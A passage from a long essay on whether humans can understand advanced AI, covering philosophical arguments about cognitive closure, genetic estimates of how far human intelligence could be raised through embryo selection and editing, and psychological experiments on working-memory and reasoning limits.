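The objection shows that having a structure does not imply that a mind is closed to any truths, and Vlerick claims no more than that. A mind's structure could still make some truths very hard to reach. People can multiply in Roman numerals, but it takes them much longer. Similarly, networks trained to multiply, rather than add, on a clock face looked messy until *The Discrete-Log Clock* described them in terms suited to multiplication.

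Even if Fodor's argument were sound, it would not establish premise 2. It would show that some truths are beyond us, but not which ones, and neither Fodor nor Chomsky claims to know exactly where the boundary lies. Hsu needs a reason to think that the theory of machine intelligence in particular is beyond us.

### McGinn's argument about consciousness

McGinn did name a particular case. He argues that people can never understand how the brain produces conscious experience. His 1989 paper assumes that some natural property of the brain, P, explains it, and asks how anybody could discover P:

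- Looking inward reveals our experiences, but not how they depend on the brain.
- Looking at the brain reveals objects and processes in space, and no arrangement of these seems to explain why there is any experience at all.
- Scientists can also infer things they cannot observe, as they did with molecules. But McGinn thinks we form such ideas by extending what we observe (a molecule is something like a very small object), and that physical facts about the brain only ever call for more physical properties to explain them.

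This argument has a gap because McGinn mostly considers evidence from the brain and evidence from experience separately. A scientist can combine them by recording people's brains while they describe their experiences, and look for a theory that explains why the recordings and descriptions match. McGinn does, however, reject the idea that we can understand a connection only if a single faculty reveals both of the things it connects.

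One of McGinn's footnotes matters more for Hsu's remedy than the argument itself. In it, McGinn writes that a large increase in general intelligence would not let our descendants solve the problem if they still formed their concepts from perception and introspection as we do. He thinks consciousness may even be quite simple, and that the difficulty for us is "not the size of the problem but its type". If advanced AI were a mystery of this sort, people with an IQ of 1,000 might understand it no better than we do. Hsu's remedy is more of the same ability, which would help only if the problem were too big for us.

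### Does the comparison with other animals hold?

These arguments rest on a comparison between humans and other animals. McGinn notes that minds are biological products, like bodies, and that monkeys can understand things rats cannot, and humans can understand things monkeys cannot. It would be odd if nothing were beyond human understanding. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds an evolutionary reason to expect limits: natural selection is economical, and our ancestors did not need to understand the universe to have children.

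In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the argument that human minds must have limits because animal minds do a "pseudo-biological argument", because it ignores the important biological fact that only humans have language. He asks his audience to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. Anyone who hears the sentence can do it at once. Dennett wonders whether a laboratory chimpanzee familiar with ropes, men and dustbins could ever combine them in this way, and admits that nobody knows. But if most human thoughts are impossible without words, the limits of wordless animals are poor evidence about ours. Words let people state a question, divide it among themselves and use each other's results. Dennett concludes that those who believe in cognitive closure now have the burden of proof. In a later book he added that anyone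 who states a supposedly unanswerable question has thereby opened it to investigation.

But a mind that can ask a question may still be unable to answer it. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. Such a mind could notice that the pressure of a gas rises with its temperature, and wonder why, but could never form the idea of a molecule. The question that the person in Charlesworth's theorem cannot answer is also easy to state. So language weakens the comparison with animals, but it does not prove that we have no limits.

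Writing and computers weaken the comparison further. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) imagine alien anthropologists who visited Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have reported that human brains had evolved to deal with slow, middle-sized objects, so humans would never understand curved space-time or quantum mechanics unless their biology changed. Human biology has changed little since, yet physicists now use both theories. The aliens' mistake would have been to judge the species by an unaided brain. Vlerick compares this to judging what a crane can lift by the strength of its operator. McGinn once wrote that people should not even attempt to fly, and Vlerick replies that they do fly, using aeroplanes.

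The story shows that one prediction of this kind would have failed, but it has a selection problem: we know which theories people eventually understood, but have no list of those they never could, if any exist. Boudry and colleagues also ask believers in closure to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help. Nobody could show that, so the lack of such a proof is not much evidence that tools will be enough. Boudry and colleagues themselves conclude only that pessimism is premature.

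They also doubt that any limit would resemble a wall. They compare it to a swamp, where each step takes more effort than the last but none is impossible. This is a good objection to McGinn, who claims that people can never solve his problem. Hsu can accept it, because his argument is about practical progress. If every advance in understanding took ten times as much money and time as the one before, people would run out of both even though no single advance was impossible.

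The comparison with animals is still partly right, because a computer's calculations add to human understanding only if someone can take in the result. No scientist could work through a climate model by hand, so a computer does it, but the scientist still has to make sense of the output. If the shortest useful account of a machine is too long for anyone to absorb, more computing power will not make it shorter.

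### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Dennett, claiming in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can understand anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online forum thread, quotes at length his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper did before. If we lack something that no amount of speed and memory could make up for, then in his view Rees is really claiming that the world cannot be explained, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

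Deutsch's idea has a parallel in computing. An adding machine can only add, but a general-purpose computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and no further improvement would let it do a new kind of computation. Boudry and colleagues suggest that other animals may be like the adding machine and people like the computer. If something similar is true of explanation, there is a level above which minds differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch guesses that any true AI would be a "general-purpose explainer", as people are. If so, people could in principle understand any idea it had.

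Deutsch's treatment of the second possibility assumes what he needs to show. Rats cannot grasp prime numbers, but that does not make prime numbers supernatural. McGinn likewise thinks that the true theory of consciousness is ordinary science that we cannot understand. Deutsch can reply that people, unlike rats, are universal explainers, but that is the claim in dispute. One participant in the thread objects that if there is something humans can't think of, no human can think of it to check.

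The first possibility raises the question of time. Suppose the shortest explanation of some machine were ten billion words long. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would read about 44 million words a year and need about 230 years to finish. Universality guarantees that she could follow each page, but she would die before the end, so for her the practical result would be the same as closure. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic blog post, says that memory and speed "can always be added on". That is true of computers up to a point, but nobody yet knows how to do the same for human brains.

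A thousand readers could finish the same explanation in about three months, but each would know only a thousandth of it. That might be enough if the machine's parts worked almost independently, because each reader could master one part and briefly tell the others what it does. But if any part could change the effect of any other, the readers would have to compare nearly half a million pairs of parts, as well as combinations of three or more.

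Passing the work to a computer has a similar drawback. Another participant in the thread says that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of formal logic correctly without having any idea why he was doing it. Because computation is universal, a person with a pencil can carry out any program's steps, but she may not understand what the program does.

Deutsch's view partly supports Hsu's position. If human limits are only limits of speed and memory, better brains would relieve them, unlike the limits McGinn describes. But better tools might relieve them too, in which case smarter people would be helpful but not necessary.

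### Having a theory and making sense of it

So far, "understand" has had two meanings. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) separate them in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* and accuse McGinn of confusing them. People can represent something if they have an accurate theory of it, and they can grasp that theory if it makes intuitive sense to them.

People can intuitively grasp a theory that is false, or get correct results about things they cannot grasp intuitively. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth, is easy to grasp but false. Mathematicians can work out that a four-dimensional cube has 16 corners and 32 edges, though probably none of them can picture one. Physicists can calculate very accurately with quantum mechanics, in which a particle can in some sense be in two places at once, though many say it still makes no intuitive sense to them.

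Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence concerns only whether we can grasp a theory of consciousness. He infers from our bewilderment about consciousness that the true theory is out of reach, but people have often been bewildered by theories they already had. The criticism is a little unfair to McGinn's 1989 paper, because its account of how people form concepts also addresses whether we can find the theory. Even so, that account depends on the claim that nothing we can imagine observing in the brain would remove the mystery, and what we can imagine is a poor guide to what we can discover.

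Understanding can also improve with practice. Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners in quantum mechanics have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, while experts often know roughly what answer to expect before they do the full calculation. That skill is close to what Feynman's test requires for understanding a network.

This bears on premise 3, because engineers can use a theory without grasping it intuitively. Satellite navigation relies on a theory of curved space-time that nobody can visualise. If people had an accurate theory of machine intelligence, they could design from it even if it always felt strange to them.

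Accuracy alone is not enough for understanding either, since even a perfect copy of a network's weights does not explain how the network works. Vlerick and Boudry take scientific understanding to require more, namely a connected set of ideas that bear on the relevant facts. Nanda and colleagues' account of angles and sines is an example. People would need more accounts like that one for large networks, and it would not matter much whether they found them intuitive.

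### Why closure about consciousness does not carry over to machines

McGinn later proposed a reason why people cannot solve some problems. According to Vlerick, McGinn's proposal is that people understand things by identifying basic elements and the laws by which they combine, such as particles and forces in physics or words and rules in grammar. McGinn thinks consciousness cannot be explained this way. Vlerick doubts that all of science fits this pattern and gives epidemiology as an exception.

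If McGinn is right, however, a neural network is exactly the kind of thing that people can understand, because its calculation consists entirely of simple arithmetical units connected by rules that its designers chose. His reason for thinking that we cannot understand consciousness is therefore also a reason for thinking that we can understand computation.

Fodor made a similar distinction in *Too Hard for Our Kind of Mind*, his review of one of McGinn's books for the London Review of Books. He shared much of McGinn's pessimism and agreed that nobody had any good ideas about consciousness. But he thought people do understand how a mechanism can compute, because "if we didn't, we couldn't build computers". If reasoning is a kind of computation, as most cognitive scientists believed, people can study how a mind reasons without knowing why it is conscious. Fodor observed that researchers had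 made remarkable progress by ignoring consciousness.

McGinn replied that what a thought is about depends partly on conscious experience, so a mystery about consciousness would also be a mystery about meaning. If intelligence required meaning of that kind, the designers of an intelligent machine would face the same mystery. Fodor said the argument worried him but did not convince him. Developers have since built systems that translate and hold conversations, even though there was no agreed theory of consciousness. These systems may or may not be conscious or mean anything by their words, but developers did not have to settle that before building them.

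None of this makes a large network easy to understand. A child can learn the rules of chess, but nobody knows the best way to play, because the rules allow so many positions. Similarly, a person can know every rule in a network with a trillion weights and still not know what the network as a whole is doing. The obstacle is the number of parts and how they affect each other. How much of that a person can take in depends on memory, speed and skill at finding patterns. People differ in all three, and Hsu believes that changing human genes could raise them far above the level of anyone now alive.

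## Genetic evidence: is there a ceiling on human intelligence, and can it be raised?

Hsu's remedy can work only if human genes could produce people far more able than anyone now alive. His lecture notes, *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), set out the genetics and the calculation behind his figure of 100 standard deviations. Hsu also co-founded a company that has screened human embryos for traits influenced by many genes, according to Biopolitical Times' *Polygenic Traits, Human Embryos, and Eugenic Dreams*.

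### What IQ and heritability measure

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as rotating shapes or recalling digits. Psychologists use this pattern to reduce a set of test scores to one number, called the general factor or g. IQ is an estimate of g on a scale where the average is 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, is 15 points. About two-thirds of people score within one SD of the average, and about one in 44 scores above 130, which is two SDs above the average.

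IQ is a crude measure, but it predicts some things. Hsu gives a correlation of about 0.4 between IQ and university performance, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. He also cites the psychologist Anne Roe, who tested 64 eminent scientists for a 1952 book and found median scores about four standard deviations above average. Few people score that high, so the figure is uncertain.

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within one population that comes from genetic differences. A simple way to estimate it is to compare identical twins, who share all their DNA, with non-identical twins, who share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. In one large Minnesota sample that Hsu reproduces, the correlation in g was 0.76 for identical twins and 0.50 for non-identical twins. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives a heritability of about 52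 per cent, and the same calculation for an Australian sample gives 70 per cent. The method assumes that families and schools do not treat identical twins more alike than other twins.

High heritability does not imply a ceiling. Average scores on some tests rose by about 30 points over the last century, far too fast for genes to be the cause, and Europeans grew nearly two standard deviations taller although height is also highly heritable. Better food and schooling produced these gains. Hsu replies that the test gains came mostly in skills that modern life exercises, and that someone like Newton already had the books and abstract ideas that most of his contemporaries lacked. So the average person in 1900 was well below their potential, but the most able people may not have been.

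### What polygenic scores do

Two people differ at a few million of the roughly three billion places in their DNA. To find which differences matter, researchers test hundreds of thousands of people and check whether people with a given variant score slightly higher or lower. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants, each weighted by its measured effect. If one variant adds 0.2 points per copy and another subtracts 0.1, a person with two copies of the first and one of the second gets 0.3.

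The best published scores predict up to 11 per cent of the differences in cognitive ability between unrelated people, according to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*, a study from King's College London. That is far below the twin estimates. Samples are still too small to measure thousands of tiny effects well, the scores miss many rare variants, and the twin estimates may be too high. In 2014 Hsu expected people to be able to predict cognitive ability from DNA within ten years, and said this would take DNA and test results from about a million people. The largest studies of intelligence have had about a third of that number.

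A score can also predict ability without measuring what genes do. Highly educated parents give their children books, money and a neighbourhood as well as DNA. The King's College study separated these influences by checking whether, in 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins, the twin with the higher score did better. The twins in each pair grew up in the same home, and chance decided which variants each inherited. *What do polygenic scores really predict?* (2026), by Yujing Lin, who worked on the study, reports that about half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families. That half doesn't help in choosing between embryos, because they have the same parents.

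### Where 100 standard deviations comes from

Suppose 5,000 variants affect intelligence, and each has a favourable and an unfavourable version. Everybody carries two copies of each variant, so a genome has 10,000 copies. If the two versions are equally common, counting a person's favourable copies is like counting heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average is 5,000 and the SD is 50. A genome with all 10,000 favourable copies would be 5,000, or 100 SDs, above the average.

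With N variants, there are 2N copies, of which N are favourable on average, with an SD of √(N/2). The best genome has N more favourable copies than average, so it lies N ÷ √(N/2) = √(2N) SDs above the mean. With N = 5,000, that is 100 SDs.

The same calculation shows why we can learn little from the most able person alive about what human genes could produce. On a bell curve, the highest of eight billion people would be a little over six SDs above the mean, and Hsu supposes that von Neumann was at about six. In this model, such a person has about 5,300 favourable copies out of 10,000. The chance of getting all 10,000 by luck is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, a number with more than 3,000 digits, so nobody with all of them would ever have been born, even if every assumption in the model were true.

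The assumptions are these:

- Each favourable copy adds the same amount whatever the rest of the genome contains.
- All the variants have equally large effects. If most effects are small and a few are large, following what statisticians call an exponential distribution, 100 SDs becomes 71.
- The two versions of each variant are equally common.
- The variants are independent, so that carrying one tells you nothing about the others.

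The result is also measured in SDs of genetic potential, which are smaller than SDs of IQ. Heritability is a share of variance, which is the square of the SD. If genes explain half the variance in IQ, the genetic SD is 15 × √½, or 10.6 points. One hundred genetic SDs are then about 1,060 points, which agrees with the "IQ of over 1,000" in Hsu's Nautilus essay.

Hsu reached 100 SDs slightly differently, by using √N with N at about 10,000 and leaving out how common each version is. But he argues in the same notes that the unfavourable version is usually the rarer one, at a frequency of perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. Most people would then already have most of the favourable versions, leaving less to gain. If p is the frequency of the unfavourable version, the best genome is √(2Np/(1−p)) SDs above the mean. For 10,000 variants, this gives 47 SDs when p is 10 per cent and 71 when it is 20 per cent.

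Hsu's value for N is also uncertain. He compared several thousand people and checked whether those further apart in ability also differed more in their DNA. He found about 40 extra differences per SD, which is less than the random noise he estimated at 50 to 100. He treats 10,000 as a rough upper bound on N because a much larger N should have produced a clear signal.

If genetic effects are unequal and the unfavourable versions are rarer, the additive model can easily give 30 SDs instead of 100. Even 30 SDs is five times as far from the average as von Neumann was.

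### Why it is not a forecast

The calculation assumes that the effects of genetic variants keep adding up far outside the range in which anyone has measured them. Hsu has good evidence that they add up within that range. Relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, and cattle breeders predict milk yield well by adding up the effects of individual variants. He also explains why addition should work even if genes interact. When two variants are both rare, hardly anybody carries both, so their interaction contributes little to the differences between people.

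But this explanation weakens the extrapolation. Hsu accepts that genes can interact strongly while the differences between people still look almost additive. In his own example, with 10,000 variants, the average person has 1,000 unfavourable ones, somebody three standard deviations below average has 1,100, and somebody three above has 900. We cannot learn what happens with zero unfavourable variants by studying people who have between 900 and 1,100.

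The problem is easy to see with height, for which Hsu's method gave about the same number of variants as for intelligence. If men average 176 cm with an SD of 6 cm, adding 100 SDs produces a man 7.8 metres tall. He would be 4.4 times as tall as the average man and, with the same proportions, weigh about 86 times as much, but his bones would be only about 19 times as large in cross-section. His skeleton would fail long before he reached that height. Nobody knows what the equivalent failure would be for a brain, or whether it would come at 8 SDs or 50.

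Variants also affect more than one trait. Geneticists have found some overlap between the variants linked to higher test scores and those linked to autism and anorexia. Each variant's side effect is tiny, and among people today higher scores mostly go with better health. But in a genome with thousands of variants all chosen for one trait, the side effects would add up too.

Finally, an IQ of 1,000 means even less than the IQ of 250 in Yampolskiy's argument. The number comes from multiplying standard deviations by 15, and we can't tell from it which ideas such a person could understand that someone like von Neumann could not.

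### Energy, wiring and evolution

A human brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about a fifth of its energy at rest. More neurons would use more energy. They would also need connections, which take up space and push other neurons further apart, so signals take longer to arrive. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster but take up still more space. The mother's pelvis also limits how big a baby's head can be at birth.

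*Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (Hills and Hertwig, 2011) argues that evolution has already balanced many of these costs, so pushing one ability further often makes something else worse. For example, stimulant drugs can improve attention in people who concentrate poorly but impair it in people who already concentrate well, because performance is best at a middle level of stimulation. In other cases the cost falls on a different task, as when a memory that retains everything also retains traumatic events.

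The drug evidence concerns a single chemical change to an adult brain, which is very different from thousands of small genetic differences present from conception. Nearly all mental abilities are also positively correlated, which is why psychologists can measure g. If trade-offs between abilities were common among people today, we would expect those with good memories to be worse at something else. Trade-offs might still become common beyond the range of ability found in people now alive.

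In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg suggest judging any proposed improvement by asking why evolution has not already made it. Sometimes circumstances have changed. A brain that used more energy was dangerous when food was scarce, but today it would need only a few more meals, and surgeons can deliver a baby with a large head. Sometimes the improvement is not what evolution selects for, since evolution favors traits that lead to more surviving children rather than a better understanding of physics. And sometimes evolution could not produce the improvement, for instance because slightly harmful mutations arise in every generation faster than natural selection removes them.

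Hsu's finding that the rarer version of a variant is usually the unfavourable one fits this picture of accumulated damage. If he is right, removing the damage could make people more intelligent without any trade-off. But a repaired brain would still need energy and wiring, and repairing it wouldn't show us how to make a new kind of brain.

Selective breeding provides the best evidence that a trait can be pushed beyond the range found in living individuals. In an experiment that began in the 1890s, breeders selected maize for more than 100 generations, some lines for high oil content and others for low. The geneticist James Crow, whom Hsu quotes, reported that the high and low lines had ended up about 32 of the original population's standard deviations apart, and that selection was still changing them. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay nearly one a day, a rate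 that probably no wild hen ever reached.

The gap of 32 SDs between lines bred in opposite directions overstates how far either line moved, and new mutations probably contributed to it. Oil content is also a much simpler trait than intelligence. Breeding has had side effects too. For example, chickens bred to grow fast are prone to lameness and heart failure. Even so, these experiments make it hard to believe that the most able people now alive are the best that human genes could produce. They don't support any particular estimate of how much more able people could be. 100 human generations would also take about 2,500 years.

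### Choosing the best of ten embryos

The quickest method available is embryo selection. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body and then place one embryo in the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo and calculate its polygenic score, so the parents can pick the embryo with the highest score.

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) estimated how much embryo selection could raise IQ with an ideal score. One couple's embryos have, on average, half the genetic variance of unrelated people, because they all draw on the same two parents' genes. If additive genetic effects explain half the variance in IQ, the SD of those effects is 10.6 points between unrelated people and 10.6 ÷ √2 = 7.5 points between embryos. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average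 1.54 SDs above the mean, so the expected gain from choosing the best of ten embryos instead of a random one is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

Real scores are much less accurate. If a score's correlation with IQ is r, the expected gain from ten embryos is 1.54 × (15 ÷ √2) × r, or about 16.3r. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues tested a formula of this kind in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019). They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men who had taken cognitive tests, then simulated each pair's children. Their score explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ, so r was 0.21. The gain was about 3 points with ten embryos and 2.5 with five, a more typical number for one round of IVF.

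Scores have improved since then, but estimates of their limits differ. The blog post *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the largest possible gain from choosing among ten embryos at 6 points, even with a perfected score of the present type. Branwen's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* puts it at 9. The American company Nucleus Genomics sells embryo selection, and its newest model explains about 19 per cent of the within-family variation it was tested on, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026).

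| Share of IQ variance the score explains | Expected gain from ten embryos, by the formula | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 3.4 points | Karavani and colleagues |
| about 14% | 6 points | implied by the limit in *Science fictions* |
| 19% | 7.1 points | Nucleus, as reported by Radar Digital |
| 33% | 9.4 points | Branwen |
| 50% | 11.5 points | implied by Shulman and Bostrom |

Nucleus's headline figure of 14.3 points is the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Parents who didn't use the service would get a random embryo, and the company puts the advantage over an average embryo at 7.2 points. That is still more than is possible according to *Science fictions*. Part of the disagreement is about how much common variants directly affect ability, apart from family background. Nucleus tested its model on about 40,000 siblings, which is the right kind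 of test, but all had European ancestry, and scores are usually less accurate for other groups. No one has followed up children born after this kind of selection.

The calculations in the table also assume that a score predicts differences between siblings as accurately as differences between strangers, except where the share was measured within families. If half of a score's predictive power comes from differences between families, as Lin found for the scores she studied, the gain halves, and the 3.4 points in the first row would become 1.7.

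For a particular child, the result would be very uncertain. Karavani and colleagues considered a case where the score explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ and the parents have average IQs. They assumed that the score and the parents' IQs together capture everything genetic. The chosen child would then have an expected IQ of about 106, but 95 per cent of such children should fall anywhere between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below the population average. They also looked at 28 real families with about ten adult children each. In most of them, the child with the highest genetic score for height was not the tallest, even though such scores predict height much better than they predict intelligence.

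Choosing from 1,000 embryos instead of ten would only roughly double the gain, because the best embryo in a group improves slowly as the group grows. Even with an ideal score, choosing from ten would raise a child's intelligence by about three-quarters of an SD. The most able people alive are already more than six SDs above average, so this kind of selection does not raise the ceiling.

Embryo selection could, however, make very able people more common, and Hsu thinks progress depends on them. If every child gained 7.2 IQ points and the spread stayed the same, the proportion of people with an IQ above 160 would rise from about one in 32,000 to one in 4,600. Almost every couple would have to use IVF for that to happen. Only a small minority do now, and few of them choose embryos for intelligence.

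### Repeated selection and editing

Getting beyond the present range would take many rounds of selection. Carl Shulman proposed a way to do this without waiting for each generation to grow up, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum:

1. Scientists make embryos from several couples' eggs and sperm, and select those with the highest scores.
2. They take stem cells from the selected embryos and turn them into new eggs and sperm.
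3. They combine eggs and sperm from different embryos to make another generation, and select again.
4. After several rounds, a woman carries one of the final embryos to term.

With an ideal score, ten rounds at 11.5 points each would add 115 points, or nearly eight standard deviations. The real gain would be lower because each round of selection leaves less genetic variation for the next. Once all the embryos carry the favourable version of a variant, selection can gain nothing more from it.

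Errors in the score would also matter more with each round. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves but sit close to one that does. Every time eggs and sperm form, chromosomes swap pieces, which separates some of these pairs. After ten rounds, a score based on people alive today might favour many variants that do nothing. The maize breeders could measure the oil in each generation and adjust their selection, but here nobody could measure intelligence until the final child was old enough to take a test.

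The main technical obstacle is the second step, making eggs and sperm from human stem cells. According to a later version of the Forum's entry, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first birth from such cells in the 2030s. Repeating the process several times would be harder than doing it once.

Gene editing would avoid the repeated rounds by changing an embryo's DNA directly. In the model with 5,000 variants, one favourable copy adds about 0.2 IQ points (10.6 ÷ 50). Raising a child's IQ by 15 points would therefore take about 70 edits, and reaching the best possible genome from an average one would take 5,000. Every edit carries some risk of damaging the genome. If each had a 1 per cent chance of causing serious damage, 70 edits would have about an even chance of causing it at least once.

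Editing also requires more precise genetic knowledge than selection does. Selecting embryos by a variant that has no effect itself can still work, because that variant is usually inherited along with a useful one on the same stretch of DNA. Editing only the variant that has no effect would achieve nothing. Researchers would have to find out which of the many variants in each region has the effect, and they have not done this for most of the regions linked to intelligence.

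In 2026, companies were still trying to show that much simpler edits are safe. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing ways to repair genes that cause disease. Such a disease can come from one faulty gene with a large, well-understood effect. Intelligence is a much harder target because thousands of variants influence it, and each has a very small effect.

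### Risks and objections

The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that polygenic screening did not yet have enough evidence of safety or effectiveness for clinics to offer it. It also said that choosing embryos for intelligence or height was outside the scope of reproductive medicine. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) likewise advises against using polygenic scores alone, even to screen for disease, partly because nobody knows the long-term effects on children's health.

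Companies sell embryo screening for intelligence anyway. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, recommended that Nucleus Genomics change or drop some of its claims. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) says that the division found Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ, height, eye colour and disease risk, and that Nucleus planned to appeal. In December, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026) reported that Nucleus was still offering predictions of intelligence. *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes scientists as divided, while professional bodies call the companies' promises premature and reckless.

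Other objections would remain even if the predictions were accurate. D'Agostino points out in *Optimized Offspring* (2026) that some families are already paying for a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford. Fechtel argues in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (2026) that screening pushes parents to make their children compete from the start of life. If everyone selected for intelligence, no one would gain an advantage over others, but science might still benefit from having more able people. Selection is therefore easier to justify as a way to advance research than as a way to get a child into a good university.

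Repeated selection also raises the concern that it treats several generations of embryos purely as breeding stock. The philosopher Robert Sparrow calls the technique a form of eugenics. In *Reproductive technologies, risk, enhancement and the value of genetic relatedness*, he defends the word because it draws attention to what the technique shares with older dreams of breeding human beings. Supporters can reply that parents would choose this freely, whereas historical eugenics relied on forced sterilisation. But the child, who would carry all the risk of an untried genome, could not have agreed to it. Editing errors could also pass to the child's descendants.

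Public opinion may not be much of an obstacle. The Forum's entry cites surveys in which between 13 and 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. More recently, *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reported a study in which 61 per cent were willing to screen embryos for non-medical traits. When 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. People seem to accept selection more readily when facing a particular choice than when asked about it in general. Avoiding a low IQ is also a more modest aim than producing someone as intelligent as von Neumann.

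### How long it would take

A child from an embryo chosen in 2027 would probably finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. Turing published his paper on computing machines at 24, an age this child would reach in about 2052. Selection would also have added only a few IQ points. If scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells by the mid-2030s and repeat the selection soon afterwards, the first people born this way would start research in the 2060s. Hsu expected in 2015 that editing embryos for intelligence would "likely have begun" by 2050. If it began then, the first edited people would start research in the 2070s.

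Changing adults' genes is no obvious short cut, since much of the brain's structure forms before birth and in early childhood. The delay also limits the proposal to make people smarter before anyone builds advanced AI, and even its sympathisers have doubts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, wrote in *New Paper* (2013) that repeated selection might make such AI safer or might only make it arrive sooner. For at least the next 25 years, any understanding that AI research requires will have to come from people whose genes nobody chose, with help from each other and from machines.

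## Experiments on people: limits of reasoning and learning from machines

Psychologists have found that most people lose track of an unfamiliar problem when they have to hold more than about four items in mind at once. To measure this limit, experimenters had to stop people from using their normal ways around it, so the result doesn't by itself show that a large machine would be beyond human understanding. Other researchers have tested whether people can learn something a machine worked out.

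### About four items at a time

Working memory holds information while a person uses it, such as a phone number between hearing it and dialling it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested a limit of about seven items. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2000) reviewed a wide range of later experiments and lowered the estimate to an average of about four.

People often seem to remember more because they group items. The letters FBICBSIBMIRS are too many for most people, but an American who notices the FBI, CBS, IBM and the IRS has only four things to remember. Psychologists call each group a chunk. To count chunks, experimenters have to prevent people from forming bigger ones, for example by making them repeat a single word so that they can't silently rehearse the list. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes experiments of this kind in which people recalled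 about three chunks, whether each chunk was one word or a pair of words they had learned together. Learning the pairs therefore doubled the number of words people could recall, from about three to about six.

Psychologists still disagree about the limit. Cowan himself listed seven opposing views, including the view that people forget because memories fade with time, not because memory runs out of room. The limit also depends on the material. According to *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, people can hold about eight digits or nearly six words, but only one or two pictures of shaded cubes.

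### Reasoning about several variables together

Remembering four things is easier than working out how they affect each other. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) showed 30 academics and graduate students bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics. The participants, who had experience with this kind of data, completed sentences describing the pattern.

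Suppose people prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and the preference is stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate cake. Statisticians call this a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. In a three-way interaction, a third variable, such as icing, changes how much the flavour affects the preference for fresh cakes. A fourth variable could change the effect of the icing, and so on. Every variable had two values, so each extra one doubled the number of bars in the graph.

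The researchers wanted to increase the number of variables people had to consider together without giving them more to read, so they compared a three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars and about as much text. They did the same with four-way problems and pairs of three-way problems.

People were significantly slower and less accurate on four-way problems than on three-way ones, and on five-way problems they did no better than chance. One participant said, "I kept losing information." The researchers concluded that people can handle about four variables at most. In the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), Graeme Halford said that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it".

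Problems with four variables are hard, but many people can solve them. *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* reports a similar test of 86 people, who first did a warm-up exercise on analogies. About 76 per cent solved both three-variable problems, and 58 per cent solved both four-variable ones.

### Why these limits say little about a trained person with a pencil

Someone who cannot work out a five-way interaction in her head can do it on paper by subtraction. The graph has 32 bars. She subtracts the frozen score from the fresh score for each of the 16 combinations of the other four variables, which leaves 16 numbers. She then pairs these by flavour and subtracts again, which leaves eight. She does the same for the remaining three variables, which leaves four numbers, then two, then one. The last number is the size of the five-way interaction. This takes 31 subtractions,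 and she never has to think about more than two numbers at a time.

Notation also helps with Halford's five-dimensional world. A cube in n dimensions has n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ edges, so a five-dimensional cube has 80. The formula is no harder to use for five dimensions than for three.

People can also combine several variables into one. *Planning Following Stroke*, which uses a method from Halford's research for rating the difficulty of tasks, gives the example of speed. Speed relates distance to time, but a driver reads it as one number on a dial. To work out how her speed would change if the same journey took longer, however, she has to go back to distance and time.

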